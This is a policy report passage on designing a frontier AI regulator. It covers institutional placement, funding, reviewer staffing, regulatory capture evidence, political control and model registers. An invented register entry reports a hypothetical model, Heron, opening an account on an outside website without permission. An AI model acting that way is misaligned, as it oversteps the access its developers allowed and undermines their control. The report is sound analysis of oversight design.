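In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a different arrangement, an independent regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to a Bloomberg report cited in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. They fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A private AI regulator could pay salaries above the federal scale, and the president would have less control over it. But a government agency would still have to supervise it, and after *Slaughter* the president can almost certainly dismiss that agency's leaders. Industry funding would also create a risk of capture.

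### An office in a ministry

An office in a ministry is quick to create and can use the ministry's lawyers and buildings. It also follows the minister's priorities. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security and could also dismiss that person, since the Act has no provision to the contrary.

The introduced bill creates this office only in one line of its definitions. It provides no budget and no special power to hire experts, and its fees would cover little beyond the cost of handling disclosure statements. Yet according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering developers' safety plans, auditors, and which changes to a model or plan count as significant. A 60-day public comment period would leave 120 days to hire staff, draft the rules and respond to comments.

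The more generous June discussion draft gave most of these duties to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing AI testing office. It also authorized $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and allowed higher pay for technical experts. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. Starting a new office would make the 180-day deadline even harder to meet.

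Trahan's planned revision could fix some of this by giving the office its own section and making the Under Secretary a presidential appointee subject to Senate confirmation, like the department's other under secretaries. The Senate could then reject an unqualified nominee or demand public commitments before confirming one. But confirmation would not prevent a later dismissal, and a dispute over a nominee could leave the office without a permanent head. The revision should therefore specify who leads the office during a vacancy.

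A separate bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would give CAISI a firmer legal basis by writing the center into law and authorizing its funding. The House Science Committee approved the bill in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported, but Saxena found that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Until Congress passes such a law, a Commerce Secretary can reorganize the center fairly easily. In 2025, the department changed the center's name from the AI Safety Institute and shifted its emphasis toward standards and competitiveness.

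Britain's AI Security Institute is also an office in a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models and does research but can't order developers to do anything, so they have given it access voluntarily. Voluntary access has helped it start work quickly but would be a weak basis for licensing.

### A unit in an existing regulator

New York put its AI office inside an existing regulator. The original RAISE Act would have sent developers' reports to the attorney general. In the final negotiations, Governor Kathy Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, moved this work to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

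The department already licenses financial companies, including cryptocurrency businesses, and enforces cybersecurity rules. It has examiners, lawyers and a system for collecting payments, which a new agency could take a year or more to put in place. But the department's leaders mainly supervise banks and insurers, and they might move people and attention away from AI if a large insurer got into trouble. Examiners also don't learn how to test a model by examining banks.

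The governor appoints the superintendent with the state senate's consent and can dismiss that person at will, so the post is no more secure than a federal one after *Slaughter*. The advantage is that the department has a reputation to protect beyond AI, so a governor who interfered too openly could also alarm the financial industry. This restraint is political, however, and is not dependable in an emergency.

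New York will pay for the office with *pro rata* charges, which divide its costs among the large developers. Each developer's bill depends on how the shares are calculated. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and six developers with combined revenue of $200 billion pay for it. Pellworth, the invented developer, earns $800 million, so it would owe $24,000 if shares were based on revenue and $1 million if they were equal. Charging by revenue would keep bills lower for newcomers, but the largest company would then supply most of the office's income.

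### A body above national level

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission appoints and can reassign the office's director, and the European Parliament and the member governments agree on the EU budget, so no single government can fire the director or cut the office's budget. This gives the office some independence from a government that wants to protect its own country's AI company.

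The office isn't independent of the Commission, however. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, so a case against a large American company may depend on trade policy as well as safety. The office also supports European AI companies and encourages businesses to use the technology. The previous section described what can happen when one body both promotes and regulates an industry.

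The EU can do this because its members had already agreed to obey common laws and had courts to enforce them. A worldwide licensing body would have neither. It would need governments to give it access to laboratories on their territory, and any large contributor could threaten to withhold its payments. An international body could more easily start by comparing test results or keeping a shared list of large training runs.

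### Money and people

Existing AI bodies vary greatly in size. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. The UK's institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. For fiscal year 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, a tenth of the annual sum in the June 2026 draft. These figures for existing bodies are only a rough guide to what a licensing office would need, because they are more than a year old and the bodies do different jobs. CAISI has also lost experienced people. Chris Fall and Paul Christiano had both left by July 2026.

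The office may never receive the full $100 million, even if a federal bill authorizes it. An authorization only permits the spending; Congress must provide the money through an appropriation, which is often smaller. If the office relied on yearly appropriations, a hostile Congress or president could weaken it without repealing its powers. Annual charges on developers are a steadier source of money. If the law lets the office keep that money and spend it over several years, a budget dispute in Washington is less likely to interrupt a review.

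Hiring is harder than finding the money. The main federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that. The power to pay above the scale would narrow the gap but not close it. The June draft included that power, and the FRONTIER Act dropped it. Agencies can also borrow people. The BRIDGE AI Act, a House bill, would create a pilot program to bring specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies into the federal cybersecurity agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

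Borrowed experts can start sooner than permanent staff, but they take their knowledge with them when they leave. Reviewers who test for weapons risks need security clearances, which can take months to get. An agency should therefore begin hiring well before its first review and keep enough permanent staff to run a test without outside help.

### How many reviewers the body needs

Suppose eight developers each submit three models or substantial modifications a year, so officials receive 24 applications. Each review takes four people 21 working days, or about a month. The total is

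24 × 4 × 21 = 2,016 reviewer-days

A full-time employee works about 220 days a year after weekends, holidays and leave, so the body would need just over nine reviewers (2,016 ÷ 220) if they did nothing but reviews. If training, meetings and research took a quarter of their time, it would need about 12. It would also need managers, lawyers and computer engineers.

| Situation | Work | Reviewers needed |
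|---|---|---|
| 24 reviews, spread evenly | 2,016 days a year | About 9 |
| 48 reviews, spread evenly | 4,032 days a year | About 18 |
| 6 reviews in the same month | 504 days in that month | 24 at once |

The number of submissions could double without any new companies if a regulator decided that smaller changes to a model count as substantial modifications. The same eight developers might then file six times a year instead of three. Because this definition affects how much the regulator must spend on staff, the people writing it should estimate the number of filings before they publish it.

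A busy month causes longer delays than the yearly average suggests. Developers watch each other and may try to release models at about the same time. Nine reviewers can form two full teams, so six applications arriving together would take three rounds of 21 working days. The last two developers would wait about three months, even if nobody else applied. If the other 18 applications arrived evenly over the next 11 months, the reviewers would have about 300 spare reviewer-days to clear a backlog of about 340, so they would still be behind a year later.

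The consequences depend on the deadline. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could finish the first two reviews within the initial 30 days and the next two with the 30-day extension. The last two would miss the deadline, so their developers could release the models before the reviews were finished.

Warner's bill would leave even less time. Developers would have to give the NSA access at least 21 calendar days before release, or about 15 working days. The bill doesn't require the agency to complete a full review in that window, but fitting in the same 84 reviewer-days of work would take six people per model instead of four.

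Outside testers could help in busy months, but MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer, the sponsor of the American AI Security Act, has said they lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviewers. The body could instead employ enough people for the peak. If a reviewer costs $350,000 a year including overheads, employing 24 instead of ten would cost an extra $4.9 million a year. That is small next to a frontier developer's budget, and a month's delay could easily cost a developer more. In quieter months the extra staff could inspect laboratories and improve the tests.

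A body that can't afford so many people needs early warning of applications. Developers usually plan large training runs months ahead, so the law could require them to give an expected submission date when they start one and update it if the schedule changes. If six models were due in the same month, officials would then have time to borrow reviewers, arrange clearances or ask two companies to stagger their applications.

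## Preventing capture by industry and by politicians

An agency with enough money and reviewers can still end up serving the developers it oversees instead of the public. It can also serve the president or governor who appoints its leaders, who might use release decisions to reward friendly companies and punish others. Some protections against industry pressure make political pressure worse, so lawmakers have to consider both.

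### How capture works

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of industry capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A rule that favors an industry often brings a large gain to a few companies and a tiny loss to each of millions of people. For example, a licensing rule might keep new developers out of the market and raise the annual profits of five established ones by $100 million each. If 100 million customers each paid $6 a year more as a result, they would lose $600 million in total, more than the $500 million the companies gained. But each company would have a good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly any customer would take the time to fight a $6 loss.

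Sam Peltzman refined the argument in 1976. Politicians also want support from consumers, so they stop making concessions to an industry once another concession would lose them more support than it gains. An industry therefore rarely gets everything it wants, and it tends to get less when the public is paying attention.

Companies also gain influence by controlling information. In a 1991 model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, lawmakers can't observe a company's true costs and rely on an agency to find out. If the agency learns something that would reduce the company's profits if reported, the company can offer officials a share of what it gains from their silence. Lawmakers can respond by rewarding officials for reporting what they find, or by changing the rules so that the company gains less from secrecy.

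The prospect of a job in industry can influence a reviewer without a bribe. Suppose a reviewer finds a flaw that would delay the next model from Pellworth, a hypothetical developer, and cost the company $80 million. The reviewer earns $180,000 and hopes to earn $900,000 at Pellworth next year. That hope is a reason to overlook the flaw, even if nobody at the company mentions a job.

Officials can also adopt an industry's worldview without expecting anything in return. James Kwak calls this *cultural capture* in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss (2014), *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. These officials believe they are serving the public, so a ban on gifts won't change their decisions.

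Stigler mostly worried about companies using regulation to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter argue in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that companies now more often try to weaken or avoid regulation. A captured AI agency could therefore be too strict with newcomers, too lenient in general, or both.

### Proving capture

People often infer capture from a decision that companies like. Carpenter and Moss think this is too easy, because almost any rule benefits someone. They would ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

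1. Define the public interest clearly enough that others could show the definition to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry deliberately sought the change, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Their definition also requires the policy to favor the industry consistently or repeatedly, so one friendly decision isn't enough.

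A 1927 decision shows why the third step matters. The Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition. Later writers treated this as a classic case of capture, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

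The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, objects that their test for capture is exceptionally demanding because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss admit that even their best example, the agency that once regulated American airlines, is open to dispute. The test is still the right one for judging an accusation of capture, but it is too strict for deciding on precautions, since an agency can record its meetings with companies before anyone has proved that those companies influence it.

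Even proven capture doesn't always justify abolishing an agency. In Moss and Carpenter's terms, the value of a regulation to the public is

B − K − C

where B is its benefit, K is its cost and C is the loss from capture. Suppose a licensing system prevents $10 billion of expected harm a year and costs $4 billion. If capture reduces its value by $2 billion, the public is still $4 billion better off than with no system, and the capture is *weak*. If capture reduces its value by $7 billion, the public loses $1 billion a year and the capture is *strong*. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. They would consider removing or replacing an agency only in that case, and would otherwise try to reduce C.

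### What officials do before changing sides

Officials often leave an agency to work for the companies it regulates, a practice known as the *revolving door*. Some of the best evidence that this can bias decisions comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

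The office assigns applications almost at random within each technical unit, and the result held when Tabakovic and Wollmann compared decisions by the same examiner. This makes it less likely that examiners simply admired firms that sent in good applications. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, where they might have hoped to work. The effect was weaker in years when firms were hiring few examiners. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions. These patterns could arise without an explicit deal, and Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim there was one.

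In one study, however, lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who left for firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher while in government. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. Compared with joining a typical firm, joining one at the 75th percentile for this kind of defense work was associated with 28% higher damages in the lawyer's SEC cases, and with a greater chance of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive.

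Such firms seem to value expertise, which a lawyer can show by winning hard cases. However, deHaan and colleagues found weaker results on some measures among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. They also couldn't study cases that the SEC never brought. An investigator at the watchdog group POGO told The New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that the group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached court. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) called the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive.

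The two studies are compatible because the jobs they examine are different. An SEC lawyer argues against opponents in a public case, where future employers can see good work. A patent examiner makes many decisions that few people notice, and each one directly helps or hurts a possible employer. A reviewer of confidential AI license applications would be more like the examiner. An agency could make the job a little more like the SEC lawyer's by publishing technical findings under reviewers' names once a decision is final, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

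### Fees and deadlines in drug review

An agency that relies on companies' fees may hesitate to offend them, as the regulator of the bank Washington Mutual perhaps did. Since 1992, drug companies have similarly paid fees toward the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of their products, and the FDA has committed to target dates for its decisions. The fees paid for more reviewers, and approvals became much faster.

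Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to later have serious safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. The study is also better evidence about deadlines than about the fees companies pay, because reviewers may rush to meet a date without wanting to please the company.

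Drug companies can't take their American applications to a more lenient agency than the FDA, which makes the fees they pay it less dangerous than those in banking. But the FDA renegotiates the fee program with the industry every five years before Congress renews it, so companies regularly help set the agency's targets. An AI agency could avoid this by setting its deadlines through a public process and charging fees under a fixed formula that doesn't depend on what it decides about a model.

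### Why AI is exposed

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) links the risk of capture to rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Frontier AI has all three. If there are only eight frontier developers, a reviewer who offends two of them has upset a quarter of the field's main employers. An agency with few experts of its own also has to ask developers to explain the systems it judges.

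Voluntary access makes this dependence worse. A developer that dislikes a critical report can give government testers less time with its next model. Testers who expect this may soften their findings even without a threat. A legal right to test models would remove that leverage, but the agency would still need people who understand the results.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in early 2024. The interviewees were AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

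| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by framing regulation as a threat in a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

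Most of the experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. Most also didn't think companies had captured American AI policy. The sample was small and American AI regulation had barely begun, so the interviews are more useful for identifying channels of influence than for measuring their effects.

One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have better data than anyone else. If companies influenced formal rulemaking this way, their written comments should contain more evidence than those of other commenters. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,664 public comments sent to federal agencies about 40 AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from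 businesses contained less evidence overall. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow industry to capture an agency. However, they counted cited sources without measuring whether a comment changed a rule. Their data also exclude private meetings, and a company with private access to officials may not need to cite sources to influence them.

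In the June 2026 paper *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for a much wider range of tactics. They listed 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They say the study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. Their list includes breaking or creatively interpreting existing laws. A company can do that without influencing a regulator, so many of the 249 instances wouldn't pass Carpenter and Moss's test.

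Groups other than developers could also gain from capturing a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that schools, doctors, lawyers and media companies could press a central AI regulator to protect them from competition. Their lobbying could make an agency too strict, so its staff shouldn't assume that everyone opposing a developer speaks for the public.

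### The lobbying over the June 2026 executive order

The executive order of June 2026 shows how hard it is to tell influence from capture. It gave the government 30 days of early access to certain models, down from 90 in a draft. Mondaq reports that President Trump was expected to sign the draft on May 21. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, people from the industry and advisers including the technology investor David Sacks lobbied against the draft, arguing that it would burden American companies too much.

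The final order also gives developers considerable influence over which models the scheme covers. Sacks called the changes "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases.

Policy clearly moved toward what the industry wanted, and people from the industry had worked for that result. It's less clear how much their efforts mattered, because the administration had long opposed heavy regulation. Sacks was both an investor and a presidential adviser, so his view could have prevailed as much because the administration shared it as because of pressure.

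The main gap in the case for capture is that nobody has shown the shorter period is worse for the public. On the previous section's assumptions, 30 days is just enough to review one model, though not a sudden rush of them, and asking for 90 days might have kept developers out of a voluntary scheme. Capture also requires a pattern of decisions, and the order is a single one.

The evidence of capture would be much stronger if internal records showed that government testers had warned they needed 60 days and officials had chosen 30 after calls from developers. A series of similar decisions would strengthen it further.

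### Political control

Politicians can distort an agency's work even when no company asks them to. In mine safety research described by Moss and Carpenter, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees affected enforcement beyond any influence from industry. Christopher Carrigan found that voters and elected legislators had also pushed the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, in a pro-industry direction.

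Control over releases would give politicians leverage over individual developers. An official could delay a model because its maker had criticized the president, and cite classified test results that outsiders can't check. The same official could speed up approval of a political donor's model. Senator Mark Warner said after the June order that he would watch for attempts to make companies change their products or terms of service for partisan purposes. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the order's attempt to avoid mandatory licensing but warned that it shouldn't become a way to punish companies, CyberScoop reported.

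Some developers' terms of service forbid military uses of their models. Mondaq notes that the order doesn't override such terms but may make broad bans harder to maintain. Developers would face more pressure under the American AI Security Act, a pending bill that would put the National Security Agency in charge of reviews. The agency is part of the Defense Department, so the department could influence when a developer released a model that the department wanted to use.

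Elected officials should still set an AI agency's general priorities. A president can reasonably ask for more tests of cyberattack abilities, as long as the request applies to every developer. Instructions about a particular company's application are much more dangerous. A law could require anyone in the White House or Congress who contacts the agency about a pending application to do so in writing, and require the agency to keep the message in the case file. Career staff could sign the test results before the agency's head makes a decision, and the head would have to explain any disagreement with them.

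Some remedies for industry capture increase political control. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz favor review by the White House budget office because it deals with every industry, so no single one can easily capture it. But the office sided with oil companies over accident reporting before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and it answers to the president. White House review therefore suits general rules better than decisions about a single model.

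Courts are harder for politicians to influence because federal judges have lifetime tenure. Elizabeth Magill, another contributor to the book, points out that judges can act only after an agency has made a decision, and only if someone with the legal right to sue brings a case. A developer would have a strong reason to challenge a refusal, but if the agency approved a dangerous model to please its developer, there might be nobody with the right to sue.

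### Matching remedies to causes

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Favoring a future employer; lobbying former colleagues | The patent study found bias but didn't test a waiting period | May discourage skilled applicants |
| Higher pay | The attraction of a company job | Mostly indirect | Government can't match developers' pay |
| Contact logs | Private pressure from companies or politicians | Logs have revealed one-sided access; their effect on decisions is unclear | People can avoid them through informal talks |
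| Funded public-interest participants | Companies have more money and information than the public | Mainly theory and case studies | The participants may lack expertise |
| Rotation of reviewers | Personal ties and shared outlook | Little direct evidence | Reviewers lose specialized knowledge |

The SEC's cooling-off rule bars former senior officials from appearing before it on behalf of clients for a year. They can still join a law firm immediately and advise it behind the scenes, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* explains. The ban limits the lobbying of former colleagues but does little to stop officials from favoring a future employer while still in government, which would require a rule that delays the job itself.

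Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against drawing that conclusion from their results alone. Talented people may refuse a government job that limits where they can work next, and the prospect of a good job later may make examiners work harder. A reasonable compromise would be to bar reviewers for a year from joining any developer whose application they recently decided, and to pay part of their salary while they wait. Reviewers should also have to report job talks with a developer and stop working on its models as soon as the talks begin.

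Better pay would reduce the temptation, but only slightly. Patent examiners typically earn between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years, while a patent attorney can start at $160,000. The gap in AI is wider. The main reason to pay AI reviewers more is to recruit good ones and keep them long enough that they no longer depend on developers' explanations.

deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between SEC lawyers hired from private firms and other SEC lawyers, though the sample was small. But an AI researcher hired from industry may still own shares in a former employer, which could be worth far more than a government salary. The agency should require new staff to sell such shares or keep those staff from working on that company's applications.

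Contact logs let journalists and courts see lobbying, though they don't stop it. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023 were with the industry. The US patent office doesn't require examiners to record their interviews with applicants, so Tabakovic and Wollmann couldn't tell how often these interviews took place. An AI agency should log calls and messages as well as meetings, and contact with politicians as well as companies.

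Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious remedy in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A public-interest group would see the same information as the regulator, take part in its negotiations with companies and have the same right to sue. The group could then challenge a lenient approval, which would fill the gap Magill identified. Companies or politicians might capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role.

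For AI, such a group would need technical staff with security clearances. Developers could pay for it through a general charge, as long as they had no say in who got the money. Daniel Schwarcz's research on consumer representatives, as summarized by Moss and Carpenter, suggests that these programs work better when the representatives have expertise and a clear common purpose. A part-time volunteer would probably achieve little against a developer's lawyers.

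Rotating reviewers could weaken their personal ties to developers, but it wouldn't stop them from favoring possible employers. The patent office already distributes applications almost at random, yet its examiners were more generous to firms that later hired them. Rotation also reduces expertise, as it did at Japan's former nuclear regulator. An AI agency could keep its specialists in pathogens or cyberattacks in their fields while changing which developers they review. Two reviewers could write separate assessments before comparing them, so that a biased reviewer would have to explain the difference.

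An AI agency should keep its technical experts together and let a separate office investigate complaints about their decisions. Some economists would instead divide oversight between several agencies, because a company would then have to influence all of them. But Nolan McCarty's work on complex industries suggests that when expertise is scarce, dividing it can leave every agency more dependent on the companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar found that three public health agencies had gained independence from industry partly by building up their own scientific expertise.

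## Designing the register and keeping its records

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large frontier developers have until January 1 to file there, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. The state's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the portal. Its experts depend heavily on information from developers, but the registration form collects very little.

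### What existing filings ask for

New York's disclosure statement covers names, addresses, owners and three contacts, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A private company must also list anyone who owned at least 5% of it in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, and most will have none. None of the required information identifies a model. Pellworth, the invented developer, could train five new models without renewing its statement early, because its owners and addresses would stay the same.

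The FRONTIER Act, the pending House bill, copies this form almost word for word but makes developers renew it every year, according to the July bill text on Representative Lori Trahan's website. Its public register would also list developers, not models. An emergency order under the bill has to name the model it stops, so officials would have to find details about the model in other reports.

In the EU, a provider notifies the Commission about each model with systemic risk, and the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of these models. The provider also keeps technical documentation on the model's design, training data, computation, energy use and testing, which the AI Office can request. China's algorithm register dates from 2022 and is separate from the safety tests for generative AI. The public can see an algorithm's name, purpose and basic workings, but only officials can see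 the company's assessment of its own security.

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed a national register with far more technical detail. Developers would report each model's size, computation, training data, architecture, hardware, security, test results, functions and monitoring, and whether its weights are public. They would register each model before release and check its entry twice a year. The register would not set safety standards or authorise any activity.

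| Filing | Status | Does it identify models? | When the developer updates it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act disclosure statement | Law, starts January 1, 2027 | No | Every two years, or when reported facts change | List of developers |
| FRONTIER Act disclosure statement | Pending | No | Every year, or when reported facts change | List of developers |
| EU notification and documentation | In force | Yes | Notification within two weeks; documentation continuously | List of models with systemic risk |
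| China's algorithm register | In force | Yes, by algorithm | Within 10 working days of a change | Name, purpose and short description |
| McKernon and colleagues | Proposal | Yes | Twice a year | Limited, to protect confidential details |

### Choosing the fields

A field belongs in the register if an official will use it to make a decision. The table applies that test to eight fields. The last column lists material that should stay with the developer or in a secure testing laboratory, where officials can inspect it if they need to.

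| Field | Decision it serves | Public | Confidential | Kept out of the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and owners | Who receives an order; which officials have a conflict of interest | Company name, owners of 5% or more | Contact details | Owners' home addresses |
| Model and lineage | Which models an order covers | Name, version, parent model | Models that supplied training data | The weights |
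| Training compute | Whether the law applies; when to plan a review | A range | The total and how the developer counted it | Training code |
| Stage of use | Which duties have begun | Release date; whether the weights are public | Internal use, planned release date | Customers' names |
| Evaluations | Whether to run more tests or delay release | Subjects, testers and overall results | Scores and test conditions | Answers that would help someone build a weapon |
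| Safeguards | Whether protection matches the danger | General description | Failure rates and known weaknesses | Passwords and exact filter settings |
| Incidents | Whether to inspect or warn other developers | Yearly totals; serious cases once it's safe | Full reports, including near misses | Users' private conversations |
| Changes | Whether an earlier review still holds | Date and short description | Reasons and repeated tests | Routine bug fixes |

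Companies often change a model without changing its name, so each version needs its own number. The developer can also file a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from the model's weights. If any weight changes, the code changes, so officials can check that the version they tested is the one on sale without holding a copy of the model.

Lineage matters because stopping one model may be pointless if its successors keep running. To enforce a FRONTIER Act order against a stopped model's successors, officials would need to know which models those are. McKernon and colleagues would group models into families and let developers maintain details only for the most capable models. This saves work, but officials could overlook a smaller model with poor safeguards. The register could still list every model in a family by name and version.

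The register should record how developers calculate training compute as well as the total, because two companies may count the same training run differently. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions, revenue and connections to New York. The register should collect that memorandum, including from developers who conclude they fall just below the threshold. The public needs only a range for compute, since an exact figure could help competitors estimate a company's costs.

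Requiring developers to register a model's parameter count and architecture is harder to justify. These details may help researchers forecast progress, as McKernon and colleagues hoped, but few decisions about a particular model depend on them. Officials could request them when needed, as in the EU. Officials should at least ask whether the developer included material on dangerous pathogens in the training data or removed it, because the answer would help them choose which tests to run.

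A register that only requires an entry before public release would have missed the model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Pellworth should instead open an entry when it starts a large training run, then record each move to internal use, limited release, public release or publication of the weights. It should also record when it retires the model, so officials don't spend time on a model nobody runs.

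Test results mean little without the test conditions. A model may fail a hacking test because it can't hack, or because the testers gave it ten minutes and no internet access. The register entry should therefore give the model version, the tools the model could use, the time limit, whether safeguards were on, and who ran the test.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the incident form to ask for the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't require the form to ask for the model's version, the cause or the developer's response. The law lets DIGIT consider requiring more information after an incident, and DIGIT should do so. It should also add a separate form for near misses, so that it doesn't overlook them as the program for dangerous pathogens did.

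How much to publish depends partly on who needs to check the register. Hadfield and colleagues proposed a ban on using unregistered models and, to support it, would let customers ask developers for evidence of registration. A developer could show a certificate, but a public list of registered models would be easier to check and harder to fake. The technical details about each model could stay confidential.

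### A sample entry

In this invented example, Pellworth registers a model called Heron in March 2027. In May, Pellworth wants to connect Heron to a web browser and let it work on each task for ten times as long.

| Field | Entry filed March 1 | Update filed May 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | PW-001, version 1 | PW-001, version 2 |
| Developer and owners | Pellworth; two founders with 30% each and one fund with 12% | No change |
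| Model and lineage | Heron 1.0; no parent model | Heron 1.1; further training of Heron 1.0; new hash |
| Training compute | 9 × 10^25 for the initial run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning; total 1.1 × 10^26 | Another 1 × 10^25; total 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Stage of use | Internal use since January 11; public release planned for March 22; weights private | Internal use since April 12; public release planned for May 24; weights private |
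| Evaluations | Completed 3 of 20 simulated break-ins; no browser; 10 minutes each | Completed 9 of 20; browser; 100 minutes each |
| Safeguards | Filter stopped 96 of 100 harmful requests | Filter stopped 88 of 100; Pellworth added a limit on which websites Heron can visit |
| Incidents | None | Near miss on April 20: Heron opened an account on an outside website without permission |
| Reason for change | First entry | New tools and longer tasks; Pellworth considers this a substantial modification |

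Heron completed three times as many break-ins as before, though its training compute rose by only 9%. A register that recorded only compute would have shown almost no change. Officials can't tell how much of the increase came from the browser, the extra time or the new training, so they might ask Pellworth to test each separately. They would also want to know why the filter now misses 12 requests in 100, up from 4.

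The March entry has to stay in the register after the update. If Heron causes harm in June, investigators will need to see what Pellworth knew in March, in May and at the time of release. Neither the company nor the agency should be able to overwrite an old version, though either can attach a correction with a date and a name.

Pellworth should file this update before the May release. Regular updates are too slow for changes like this. In its current guidance, DIGIT asks for summaries of risks from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review, so a summary covering early April might not arrive until late July. Twice-yearly checks could leave an entry out of date for almost six months, but they are still useful for catching changes that a developer forgot to report.

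In New York, Pellworth would have to publish a transparency report about a "substantially modified" version of Heron no later than that version's release. But the company's own safety plan describes how it decides whether a change is substantial. A register could instead name some changes that always count as substantial, such as new tools, a much longer working time or published weights.

### Four registers that fell short

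American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the main data. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre examined 4,209 trials with results due and reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that only 41% had met the deadline and about 64% had posted results at all. The Food and Drug Administration could seek more than $10,000 for each day of delay, but it hadn't fined anyone by then. It sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

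Goldacre's team had to build its own website to show which trials were overdue. An AI register should show overdue filings itself. It can calculate each due date, send the developer a warning a week ahead, and mark a late filing on the public list the next morning. An official would then have to send a formal notice or record a reason for an extension. Public embarrassment may not be enough to make developers file, but it doesn't depend on an agency being willing to go to court.

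The EU's chemical register had the opposite problem, because companies filed on time but often left out important information. A law called REACH requires companies to register any chemical they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year, and to include safety data. The European Chemicals Agency closely checked nearly 300 filings in 2018 and found important gaps in about three-quarters of them. The agency often chose filings it already suspected, so that share may not hold for all filings. The law originally required the agency to check only 5% of filings, and the EU raised this to 20% in 2020.

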